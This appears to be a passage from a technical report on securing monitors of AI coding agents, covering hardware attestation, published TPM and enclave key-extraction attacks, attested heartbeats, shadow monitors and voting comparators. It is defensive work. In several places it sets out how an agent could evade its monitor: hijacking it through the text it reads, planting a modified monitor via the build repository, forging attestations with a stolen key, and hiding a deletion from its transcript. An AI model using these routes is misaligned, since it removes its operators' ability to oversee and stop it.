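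Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, write that many rented GPUs give ordinary customers no way to request attestation. They propose a software-only test that measures small delays in the GPU's memory, which reveal the chip's internal layout. On a B200, for example, fetching data from the other half of the chip takes 30 cycles longer. The test can confirm that the provider supplied the promised type of GPU, but it is a weak substitute for an attested record of the firmware.

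### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation proves that a machine with a genuine key loaded known code, but only if the hardware is sound. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's designs.

The approved code may have a bug. If it skips every command longer than 4,000 characters, every server running it will still correctly attest that it is running the approved version. The code may also receive false input, such as file records from a compromised host that leave out a deletion.

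An attacker can also take over the monitor after it has loaded. The coding agent writes much of the text that the monitor reads, so a flaw in the code that processes this text could let the agent take over the running monitor. The file on disk and the measurement in the register would stay the same. Restarting the monitor from a clean copy every day limits how long a takeover can last, unless the agent repeats the attack.

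### Measuring software while it runs

Linux can extend measured boot beyond startup with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Depending on the operator's policy, the kernel hashes each program, library or driver before it loads, records the hash in a list and adds it to a TPM register. If an attacker installs and runs a new tool on the monitor's server, an unfamiliar hash appears in the next quote. The kernel normally hashes a file again only if it has changed, so most of the overhead comes when software first loads.

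IMA measures files, so it misses an attacker who alters only a program's memory. The attacker doesn't need to add code. In return-oriented programming, they overwrite the addresses that tell the program where to continue, linking short pieces of its existing code into a new sequence. Every instruction comes from the approved program, and the file's hash is still correct.

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, respond to this by measuring the path that a program takes through its own code. They replace each instruction that can send the program to a different place, known as a branch, with a call to a measurement engine in a protected part of the processor. The engine updates a running hash in much the same way as a TPM register:

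new hash = H(old hash, current block of code)

The verifier works out the legitimate paths in advance and stores their hashes. If an attacker diverts the program, the final hash matches none of them. A loop that can run up to 1,000 times would produce a different hash for each number of repetitions, so C-FLAT measures each path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took it.

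Abera and colleagues tested the method on the control program of a syringe pump, which delivers small amounts of medicine. In one attack, they diverted the program so that the pump released liquid without a request, and the resulting hash was not on the verifier's list. In another, they changed only the stored dose. The program then followed a legitimate path, but the verifier could tell from the number of loop repetitions that the pump had delivered the wrong amount.

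The measurements added 1.2 seconds when the pump delivered half a millilitre over an hour, a slowdown of about 0.03%. At the highest flow rate considered, the slowdown was 0.13%. These percentages are low mainly because the pump spends most of its time waiting. The added time rises in proportion to the number of branches, so a program that keeps the processor busy would slow down much more. In a second test, with a soldering iron controller, the measurements took 237 microseconds per control cycle.

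The method doesn't transfer well to a monitor for coding agents. The syringe program has only 13,000 instructions, and Abera and colleagues acknowledge that finding all possible paths through a general program is an unsolved problem. C-FLAT also doesn't cover attacks that change data without changing the path. For example, a program that sends a file over the network follows the same path if an attacker makes it send a private key. Language models are an extreme case because they perform almost the same sequence of operations whatever text they process. If the agent hid an instruction in its code that persuaded the monitor to approve a theft, the monitor's control flow would look normal.

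Path measurement is more useful for the small, fixed parts of a monitor, such as the program that intercepts file operations. Chevalier and colleagues built a coprocessor that makes similar checks on firmware. It raises an alarm by itself, whereas C-FLAT produces evidence only when the verifier requests it.

### Heartbeats with fresh evidence

Attestation can make heartbeats much harder to forge. When the monitor in the example starts, it creates a temporary key pair and includes a hash of the public key in its quote. If the verifier accepts the quote, a key service encrypts the heartbeat key with that public key and sends the encrypted key to the monitor. Only the monitor that requested the quote can decrypt it. A modified monitor produces a different measurement and never receives the key, so the collector detects a missing heartbeat.

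Systems commonly use attestation to decide whether to release secrets. *RFC 9334* describes a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the customer's device passes a check, and *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) mentions releasing secrets as a normal step after successful attestation.

Releasing the key once doesn't help if an attacker takes over the monitor later. Each heartbeat should therefore contain a new quote that includes the collector's latest challenge. If the quote covers a register that IMA updates as well as the boot measurements, the collector learns within one heartbeat interval that new software has started on the monitor's server. The boot measurements alone would add little to what the collector already knew. A new quote also protects against a stolen heartbeat key, because an attacker who uses the key on another machine can't produce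 a matching quote.

An attacker who exploits a memory-handling flaw in the kernel could still stop IMA from recording anything further. The heartbeats and quotes would then both look normal, so the operator also needs test events.

Attested heartbeats also create more work and another point of failure. With 1,000 monitors and a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the verifier must check 100 quotes a second. If the verifier breaks down, the collector can't confirm any of the monitors, even if they are all healthy. The operator can reduce the load by asking for a full quote only once a minute, but new software on a monitor's server could go unnoticed for up to a minute.

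*RFC 9334* describes a watchdog timer in a protected part of a device that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the device passed its attestation checks. Its purpose is to stop malware from blocking the restarts that updates need to take effect. On the monitor's server, such a timer could restore a clean copy of the monitor even if the attacker controlled the operating system.

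### DARPA: absence as a sign of physical capture

Most attestation schemes assume that nobody opens the device. This is reasonable for a server in a locked data centre, but less so for power sensors or network monitors spread around an office. Somebody could take one home, extract its key and return it with different software.

*DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016), short for "Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks" and unrelated to the US defence agency, proposes a protocol to detect physical attacks. It relies on the fact that most such attacks on a chip require the attacker to disconnect or switch off the device. Removing a chip's packaging and probing its circuits takes hours to weeks, so if the devices regularly exchange heartbeats, a captured device will miss at least one.

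At fixed intervals, every device sends its neighbours a signed heartbeat with the current time, and they pass it on until it has reached the whole network. Each device records which heartbeats it received. The operator doesn't have to be present and can collect the records later. An attacker who has extracted a device's key can sign heartbeats from then on, but the other devices' records already show a gap in its heartbeats. The scheme works even if the attacker captures all but one of the devices, because the remaining device still has an accurate record.

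A device can be absent without being detected for at most the heartbeat interval, plus twice the largest difference between two devices' clocks, plus the longest time a message needs to cross the network. For example, with a heartbeat every 10 minutes, clocks that agree to within a second and messages that take up to 15 seconds, the limit is 617 seconds, so an attack that takes several hours would be easy to detect. In a simulation with 1,000 devices and very slow radio links, a complete exchange of heartbeats took about 13 seconds.

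Ibrahim and colleagues found a way to defeat a simple version of the protocol by combining physical and remote attacks. The attacker captures one device while malware slows the clocks on all the others, so they accept the captured device's late heartbeats as on time. Every device therefore needs a clock that its software cannot change. An ordinary real-time clock chip is enough if nothing on the device can write to it.

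The protocol detects only absences, and most absences probably have innocent causes such as flat batteries or lost messages. Ibrahim and colleagues accept the resulting false alarms because they care more about not missing an attack, but they don't estimate how often false alarms would occur. The protocol also doesn't cover attackers who extract a key from a running device, for example by measuring its power consumption. Ibrahim and colleagues think people would probably notice such an attack because the equipment is bulky, but an attack on a device in an empty room might go unnoticed.

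### Keeping the expected values current

Each legitimate update to the monitor, the kernel or the firmware changes a measurement, and the verifier can't distinguish an unannounced update from an attack. If 1,000 monitors install an update before the verifier has the new values, all 1,000 fail their next check.

Chained registers make this worse because each combination of approved versions produces a different final value. If three components have two approved versions each, there are 2³ = 8 correct final values, and with ten components there are 1,024. The verifier doesn't need to store them all if the machine sends the list of individual measurements along with the quote. The verifier recalculates the register from the list and checks that the result matches the signed value, so a false list would be detected. It can then look up each measurement separately, which requires only 20 expected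 values for the ten components.

During an update, the operator has to add the new value to the list before the first server restarts with the new software, and remove the old value after the last server has restarted. If the operator removes the old value too early, healthy monitors fail attestation. If it stays on the list, an attacker can reinstall the old version, with all its known flaws, and still pass. A key service with an outdated list will also not release the heartbeat key to a correctly updated monitor.

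Many of the expected values must come from other companies. Nvidia publishes the values for its drivers and GPU firmware, but a cloud provider may update its own firmware without telling customers the new value in advance. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a common format for manufacturers to publish expected values. The format was still a draft in early 2026, and it would not help with suppliers that don't publish their values.

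Automating updates to the verifier's list of approved hashes can remove much of the protection. Suppose a build system compiles whatever is in the monitor's code repository, hashes the result and sends the hash to the verifier. If the coding agent can write to that repository, its modified monitor will get a valid entry on the list and pass attestation on every server. The person who approves each release should also sign the list, using a key that neither the agent nor the build system can use. A second build on a separate machine can confirm that the approved source code produces the expected hash.

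Detection rules are a particular problem because they may change every day. If the measurements include the rules file, somebody has to approve a new expected value for every change, but if the measurements leave it out, an attacker can empty the file without affecting the attestation. One solution is for the measured monitor to accept only rules that the operator has signed, so that its measurement stays the same when the rules change. An attacker could still restore an old set of rules with a valid signature, so each heartbeat should include the version number of the rules in use, and the collector should reject any number lower than the last.

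## How attestation hardware has held up against attack

An attestation is convincing only if only the chip can use its signing key. Since 2019, researchers have extracted these keys from Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips that record measurements, and from the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that protect confidential virtual machines. One attack needed only a network connection, while others needed less than $1,000 of equipment and brief physical access to a server with its case open.

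### Two attacks on TPMs

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed two TPMs as they produced signatures. One was Intel's firmware TPM, which runs as software on the Intel Management Engine, and the other was a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. Each signature uses a new secret number, and both TPMs finished sooner when that number was small. The researchers could calculate the private signing key from enough of these timings.

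| Attacker's access | TPM | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator on the machine | Intel | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator on the machine | STMicroelectronics | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user on the machine | Intel | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Network connection only | Intel | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

The network attack targeted a server that used a TPM attestation key to prove its identity to anyone who connected. The attacker connected repeatedly from a machine on the same local network. A monitor's server also signs challenges that arrive over a network, so it should answer only its verifier. That restriction does not stop someone who can watch the traffic, because a monitor that signs one quote every 10 seconds produces 44,000 signatures in about five days. Encrypting the quotes helps, because the attack requires the signatures as well as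 their timing.

The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a certification that explicitly covers timing attacks. Intel traced its own flaw to an outdated version of its cryptography library and released new firmware in November 2019, nine months after the researchers reported the problem. STMicroelectronics revised its chip, and the researchers confirmed that the new version resisted the attack.

*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on AMD's firmware TPM that requires physical access. With less than $200 of equipment and two to three hours per machine, the researchers extracted a secret unique to each processor and used it to decrypt everything the TPM stored, including secrets that a TPM should release only when its registers hold the right values. If a monitor's server relied on this protection for its heartbeat key, a thief could read the key without starting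 the approved software.

A PIN or password can limit the loss when a TPM is compromised. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can require one alongside the TPM, so the attacker still has to guess it. Jacob and colleagues estimate that guessing takes half a second for a four-digit PIN and about two years for a 20-character password. An intact separate TPM limits the number of attempts, so even the four-digit PIN would last 3.5 days.

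Separate chips are vulnerable in a different way, because they exchange data with the processor over exposed wiring. Dell describes research in which people with physical access to certain PCs intercepted BitLocker keys on that wiring. A firmware TPM has no such wiring to tap, but it depends on the security of the processor that runs it. AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* rates the faulTPM flaw as high severity, and Jacob and colleagues conclude that there is no effective fix for existing processors.

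### Attacks on server memory

Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) encrypt the memory of part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave signs TDX attestations, so an attack on SGX can also undermine TDX.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the trouble to Intel's switch to deterministic encryption, which Intel made to raise the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB on PCs to 1 TB on servers. The same data at the same address now always produces the same encrypted value, so anyone who can observe the traffic between the processor and the memory can recognise repeated values, and sometimes work out what they are, without breaking the encryption. The server version also dropped the earlier protections against altering memory or restoring old contents.

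To observe that traffic, an attacker needs an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. Two research groups published three interposer attacks within about a month in autumn 2025.

The first group, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, had already broken server memory protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The group then built Battering RAM, an interposer that gets around the strongest protections on the market. According to KU Leuven, the interposer costs less than 50 euros, and someone with access to the motherboard can use it without leaving a trace.

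The second group, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, developed a more passive attack called WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its interposer only reads memory traffic, can be built from second-hand electronics for under $1,000, and lets an attacker extract the SGX attestation key. WireTap and Battering RAM both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and the second group's next attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000.

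Researchers took an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was "UpToDate", the best result that Intel's attestation can return. They also extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest servers. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it protects only against software on the host, not against a device attached to the wiring. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the server's owner can easily get.

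Stronger attestation would not solve the whole problem, because attackers can also steal an application's own keys. Chuang and colleagues took one directly from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, and used it to obtain the network's master key without needing an attestation key.

### The published record

Some attacks on TEEs need no special hardware. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat AMD SEV-SNP's memory integrity, followed in 2024 by Heckler and TDXdown against Intel TDX. In February 2025, Google reported that AMD's processors used a weak hash to check the signature on microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, so an attacker could load a malicious version. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google claim in a paper that a malicious cloud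 host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel responded to the paper in *TDXRay* (2026).

The table lists the best-documented attacks.

| Year and attack | Component | Access needed | Reported cost | Guarantee lost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, TPM-FAIL | Intel firmware TPM; STMicroelectronics TPM | Network or ordinary user (Intel); administrator (STMicroelectronics) | No special equipment | Secrecy of signing keys | New firmware; revised chip |
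| 2023, faulTPM | AMD firmware TPM | Physical, 2–3 hours | Under $200 | Secrecy of everything in the TPM | Bulletin rating it high; no effective fix for existing processors |
| 2024, BadRAM | Server memory protection | Physical | – | Isolation of protected memory | Software fixes |
| 2025, Battering RAM | Intel SGX; AMD SEV | Physical, brief | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory; AMD attestation | Intel: out of scope, with an optional protection on newer processors |
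| 2025, WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| 2025, TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, plus control of the kernel | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of attestation keys (Intel) and application keys (AMD) | Both: out of scope |
| 2026, TDXRay | Intel TDX | Control of the host | No special equipment | Secrecy of some data in use | Advice on writing resistant software |

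These studies don't measure how often attestation fails in use. Researchers choose hardware they expect to be able to break, and Jacob and colleagues demonstrated their full attack on three systems. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many attested machines real attackers have compromised, which is hard to find out if the attack leaves no trace. The cluster of results in 2025 shows that two groups were studying the same weakness, not that servers became less secure that year. A year with few such results would be equally weak evidence that servers had become safer.

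### Why a stolen attestation key is so damaging

An attacker who buys a server and extracts its attestation key can write any measurement into a report, sign it and send it from an ordinary laptop. The report would pass all of the verifier's checks, even if no copy of the approved monitor was running anywhere. As the WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025), the key lets an attacker pass as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

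An attacker who breaks into one server compromises its monitor, and the operator can end the intrusion by restarting from a clean copy. But a stolen key still works after any number of restarts, and from anywhere, for as long as verifiers accept it. The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted is especially powerful because it certifies other attestation keys. They could use it to create new ones at will, so compromising a single server would be enough to fake attestations for any number of monitors that don't exist.

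In the coding-agent example, the forged monitor would also get a heartbeat key from the key service. The collector would then receive regular heartbeats with fresh evidence from a program that never checks a tool call.

A forged attestation of a confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU check that runs inside it. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

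The best defence is for the verifier to accept only particular processors. If the operator lists the processors in its own locked server room, a key from a server the attacker bought is useless, and the attacker must steal a key from a listed machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, or a looser check that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing both. Lists are harder to maintain for rented virtual machines, because the cloud provider decides which physical server runs them.

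### What revocation and updates can repair

If a key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke it by adding its certificate to a published list, which verifiers should check before they accept a quote. But the manufacturer must first know which key leaked, and a forged quote looks just like a genuine one, so the theft may go unnoticed until the attacker publishes the key or uses it carelessly. Revocation also prevents the genuine server's monitor from passing attestation until the server has a new key.

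Revoking keys one at a time is impractical when a firmware flaw affects every machine of a certain model. Manufacturers instead release corrected firmware, and verifiers stop accepting machines that haven't installed it. Some chips derive their signing key from a permanent secret and the firmware version, so an update also gives the machine a new key. This protects the machine if the attacker learned only the old key and not the permanent secret. Intel's repair for TPM-FAIL stopped further leaks, but operators of affected machines also needed to replace their keys because attackers might already have stolen them.

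An update can't help if an attacker has the processor's permanent secret, which Jacob and colleagues extracted from AMD's processors. With the secret, reading the TPM's current contents takes about 15 minutes and requires only a copy of the data on the motherboard's firmware chip. The attacker could extract the secret before the machine reaches its buyer and copy the data later.

The servers attacked in TEE.fail were running the latest firmware. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory, so a server with a replacement key would be open to the same attack. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

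Revocation and updates also do not undo what the attacker has already done with the key. The operator has to replace every secret that the key service may have released, and can no longer rely on attestations received after the earliest date the key could have been stolen. Logs from outside services may show what happened in that period.

### The vendors' limits, tested against three attackers

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with an interposer, and that it had published this limit in 2021. It does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical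 attacks.

Intel offers an optional mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that checks whether anyone has altered the memory. This helps against Battering RAM but probably would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because both only read data.

When the attacker is a coding agent, the vendors' position is reasonable, because the agent can't attach a device to a motherboard. Only the software attacks matter in this case. TPM-FAIL required the least access, and an operator can avoid it by updating the firmware. AMD's first-generation Zen and Zen+ processors are a poor choice for a monitor's server, because Jacob and colleagues argue that an unpatchable flaw could expose the TPM to an attacker who in some cases needs only privileged software access. TDXRay and CacheWarp matter only if the agent has first escaped its virtual machine and taken over the host.

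Some of these attacks could harm a monitor without stopping it. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts a model's weights from protected memory. An agent with a copy of the monitor's model could test actions privately until it found one that the monitor approves. Intel's remedy for TDXRay is to write software whose memory accesses don't depend on secret data, which is standard practice in cryptography but much harder for the large and varied software around a language model.

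An agent without physical access might still benefit from a physical attack, because someone else could extract an attestation key and publish or sell it, and the agent could then use it. A list of accepted processors protects against this as long as the key comes from a processor that isn't on the list. The agent might also persuade or pay someone to install an interposer, though none of the published studies examines this.

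Vendors exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, which removes much of the protection confidential computing promises against a dishonest data-centre operator. All three interposer attacks are relevant here, and their cost is negligible for a business. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers consider rogue cloud employees and data-centre technicians plausible attackers.

Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain services let anyone join with their own hardware, so the person with physical access is the one the TEE is supposed to restrain. One such service, BuilderNet, processes millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without detection.

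Large cloud providers have less to gain and more to lose from tampering, and many customers trust them. After a timing attack on Intel TDX appeared in October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concluded that none of the company's current TEE products was directly affected, because it hosted them with providers it trusted not to tamper with the hypervisor. That judgement may well be sound, but it depends on trusting the provider, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary. Attestation still protects such customers from the provider's remote administrators and from intruders, who outnumber the technicians who can open a server.

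**A state** can use all of the published attacks and can spend far more than a university laboratory, so the prices in the table are upper limits on what such attacks cost. It can compel a data centre to grant access, and the Battering RAM researchers list law enforcement and tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping among the realistic threats. It could perhaps also pressure a manufacturer to sign false certificates, and then even perfect hardware would not help. An operator who worries about states should treat attestation as a useful record of software versions and rely on physical security and independent evidence for the rest.

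### Using chips to verify AI development

Some researchers want to use similar hardware to let governments check how companies and other countries develop AI. The monitored system would be a data centre, and the monitor would sit inside its chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computation a training run used, how many other chips they were connected to, or roughly where they were. Chips could also refuse to work without a current licence.

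The case for using chips is that they are physical objects and, unlike data or algorithms, hard to copy. A few companies also dominate their production. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could target them with little effect on other electronics. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that reliable location reports could reduce the need for broader export controls.

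The weakness is that the party being monitored also owns the chips. A company or state that wants to hide a training run has the hardware in its own building and as much time as it needs to attack it. Intel and AMD exclude this situation from their guarantees. O'Gara and colleagues set a much higher standard, calling for resistance to both remote and physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, potentially including states. Their list of building blocks includes TEEs, tamper-proofing, secure clocks and a secure power source.

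A system that relied on current server TEEs would fall well short of that standard. The interposer attacks don't transfer directly to AI chips, because their memory is in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. But Chuang and colleagues bypassed Nvidia's protection by forging the attestation of the server that hosted the GPU, so a tamper-resistant GPU would not be enough by itself.

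O'Gara and colleagues present their mechanisms as subjects for research rather than finished designs. Their report grew out of a workshop in August 2024 and lists open questions for each mechanism, including how to resist tampering without exposing the owner's trade secrets. They also stress that changing chips takes a long time, so governments have to start work on the technology before they need it.

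Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what would happen if such monitoring failed. The paper describes an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size and gathers AI chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors at those sites could look for interposers, which would make physical attacks riskier, though a key taken from a chip elsewhere would still be a problem. Barnett points out that the agreement could be undermined even without tampering, because states may stop trusting it if they think a rival has probably subverted the monitoring.

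They could then demand full visibility into everything that runs on the chips, which would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That check doesn't depend on any signing key, but it gives up all the economic benefits of running existing AI systems. Barnett classes the subversion of hardware monitoring as reversible, but warns that somebody could use it to train a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime. That would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted.

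## Shadow monitors and whether their errors are independent

A stolen attestation key can make a fake monitor look genuine, and a genuine monitor can still miss an attack. A shadow monitor can reveal either problem. It watches the same activity as the original, and a comparator checks whether their findings match. The shadow monitor helps only when the original fails and the shadow doesn't, so its value depends largely on how often the two fail together.

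"Shadow monitor" has no settled definition. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses "shadow" for AI agents that run on a company's computers without its approval. The company OpenServ sells "Shadow Agents" that check each output of an AI system before it goes out. Engineers who use the term for a second monitor may mean an identical copy of the original, a monitor built differently, or a comparison between two views of the same machine.

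### Copies and differently built monitors

An identical copy of the monitor on another machine is the cheapest of these designs. If the agent shuts down one copy or edits its rules, the other keeps working, and the difference between them exposes the tampering. But the copies share every design flaw. Monitors based on language models are a partial exception. These models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a copy sometimes catches what the original missed, although both have the same systematic blind spots.

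The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a classic case of a backup that failed in the same way as the original. Two identical units with identical software measured the rocket's motion, one active and one in reserve. The software stored a value related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value had stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, for which the software was written, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster. The value exceeded the limit in both units, during a calculation that had no purpose after lift-off. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which treated it as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The rocket broke apart about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

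A comparator that treats a crashed monitor's error message as "no threat found" would make the same mistake as the flight computer.

A differently built monitor has a better chance of catching what the original misses. Ordinary software uses this idea in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the results. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the approach was first proposed in 1978, and cost was a major obstacle because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the idea again.

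*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested two monitors on an AI agent's workflow, alone and together. One checked the order and timing of events, and the other read the destination and text of the agent's reports. The text monitor missed cases where an approval was absent or out of date, while the timing monitor couldn't detect a report whose text didn't match its stated classification. The researchers fed the monitors fixed sequences of actions with errors chosen in advance, so the test shows that each monitor can catch errors the other misses, but not how often this would happen with a real agent.

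### GhostBuster: two views of the same machine

A monitor can compare two views of a system and look for contradictions rather than attacks, as Livewire did with its two lists of processes. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a Microsoft Research tool that finds hidden files this way. Hidden programs on Windows typically intercept requests for a list of files and delete their own names from the answer. GhostBuster makes one list with the normal Windows functions and another by reading the disk's index directly. A file that appears only on the second list is probably hidden.

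Wang and colleagues call this a cross-view comparison and contrast it with a cross-time comparison, which compares a machine's present state with an earlier one. The cross-time method, which Copilot used, detects a wider range of attacks but also flags legitimate updates. The cross-view method flags only hiding, which legitimate programs rarely do.

GhostBuster detected all 12 of the real hiding programs in the study. Ten of them hid files, using six techniques, and detecting them didn't require knowing which technique each one used. On eight test machines, comparing the two lists of files raised no false alarms. The scan took between 30 seconds and seven minutes on seven of the machines and 38 minutes on the eighth, which had a much fuller disk.

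Comparing two views of a system fails if both contain the same false information. FU, one of the test programs, hid processes by removing them from a list inside the Windows kernel. GhostBuster's basic mode used that list as its source of truth, so the hidden processes were missing from both views and the comparison found nothing. Detecting them required an advanced mode that read a different kernel table.

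It is more reliable to take one of the views from outside. Wang and colleagues restarted the machine from a clean CD and scanned the disk while the hiding program wasn't running. This takes longer, and because files change during a restart, it raised two or fewer false alarms on most machines and seven on one. When they shut down a virtual machine and scanned its disk from the host, they got no false alarms because both scans covered the same contents. Lists of running processes are harder to check from outside because they disappear when the machine stops. For those, Wang and colleagues recommended a card like Copilot's.

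GhostBuster doesn't detect programs that make no attempt to hide, or that hide somewhere neither view covers, such as in firmware. Two monitors are most useful together when evading one makes the other more likely to raise an alarm, and GhostBuster complements a monitor that looks for known threats in this way. Wang and colleagues infected a machine with the rootkit Hacker Defender, and an antivirus scanner with the right signature missed it because the rootkit concealed its files. They then ran GhostBuster's code inside the scanner. GhostBuster detected the hiding if the rootkit hid from the scanner, and the scanner recognised the signature if it didn't.

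For a coding agent, the two views could be its transcript and the host's record of file operations. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compared these to study how agents respond to module shadowing, in which a malicious file takes the place of a software module they need. The study ran 15 models through 90 trials. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every time a file in the workspace was created, changed, deleted or renamed. Matching this record with the agents' transcripts showed whether the malicious code had run and whether the agent's final report was accurate. OpenAI has likewise used network logs as a second view of its agents' activity.

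### From two records to one alarm

Suppose the coding agent runs a test script, deletes a backup, and leaves the deletion out of its transcript. The host's record includes the deletion, but the comparator must still check that record against the transcript before it can raise an alarm.

The comparator first has to align the two records, which is difficult because a single tool call such as "run the tests" can cause thousands of file operations. Timestamps help, but if the two clocks differ by two seconds and the agent issues a tool call every second, the comparator will often match an operation with the wrong call. A better method is for the host to record the process each tool call started and that process's children, so that the comparator can link most operations to a tool call without relying on the clocks.

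Comparing the transcript with the host's record requires a common format, since the transcript may contain a short file name where the host's record has a full path. A file operation without a matching tool call suggests hidden activity, while a tool call without the expected operations may mean that the command failed or that the agent claims to have done something it never did.

Many differences between programs' outputs are not signs of a fault. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe an earlier study in which some programs seemed to have failed only because they had done the same calculation in a different order and rounded differently. In their own experiment, they gave all the programmers a function that treated nearly equal numbers as equal. They also describe the Airbus A310, where two programs on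 different processors control the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings. The system disconnects only if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time.

Each tolerance also gives an attacker something to exploit. If the comparator ignores everything in a folder of temporary files, the agent can collect stolen data there. If it ignores disagreements shorter than five seconds, it misses a theft that takes four. An operator should make each tolerance as narrow as possible, for example by allowing one named program to write one type of file to one folder.

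When a disagreement remains, a person or program has to decide how to respond. If one record is much harder to falsify, the comparator can use that one. Otherwise the system can move to a safe state without determining which record is right. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. The safety controllers that the TRITON malware attacked in 2017 had a similar cross-check between processors. The A310 can disconnect its flap system because the crew has backup procedures. Stopping a coding agent is usually safe too, although it may leave a database migration half-finished. If stopping is too disruptive, the operator can ask a person or add more monitors and take a vote.

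### How many monitors a vote needs

A comparator can detect that one of two monitors is wrong, but it can't identify which. Adding a third monitor lets it follow the majority if only one is faulty. In general, outvoting f faulty monitors takes 2f + 1 monitors in total, because the f + 1 working ones are then a majority.

This assumes that the comparator is trustworthy. Without one, the monitors have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, and three monitors are no longer enough. Suppose monitor A observes a theft and has to tell B and C, who then tell each other what A said. If B hears "theft" from A, but C claims that A said "nothing happened", C may be lying about an honest message, or A may have told them different things.

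B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to respond in the same way. If C is the liar, B should believe A, so B must always act on what A told it directly. C must follow the same rule. But if A is the liar, B acts on "theft" and C acts on "nothing happened", so the two honest monitors disagree. A fourth monitor, D, solves this because B, C and D can compare what A told each of them and take the majority.

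Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating f faulty participants this way takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so four monitors for one fault and seven for two. Digital signatures reduce the number, because C can show B the message that A signed, and A can't deny sending it. Most operators of coding agents already have a collector that can act as the comparator, so they can use the smaller number as long as the collector is secure.

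Extra monitors provide little protection if an attacker controls the comparator that checks whether their verdicts agree, because the attacker can leave all the monitors running and report that they agree. The comparator therefore belongs in a separate security domain, and the monitors' verdicts need the same signatures and counters as heartbeats. The comparator should treat a missing verdict as a disagreement. The operator can test the comparator occasionally by giving it two contradictory verdicts and checking that an alarm goes out.

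A comparator can at least be much simpler than the monitors it compares. If each monitor has to answer "allow", "block" or "unsure", the comparator can be a program short enough for people to check thoroughly, which is the purpose of Anderson's size requirement. A language model that compares the monitors' written explanations would be much harder to check. Those explanations may also quote text from the agent, and the agent could use that text to manipulate the comparator as well.

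All of these thresholds are based on the number of faulty monitors, regardless of the cause. If one flaw makes all three monitors miss the same attack, they will all vote for the same wrong result.
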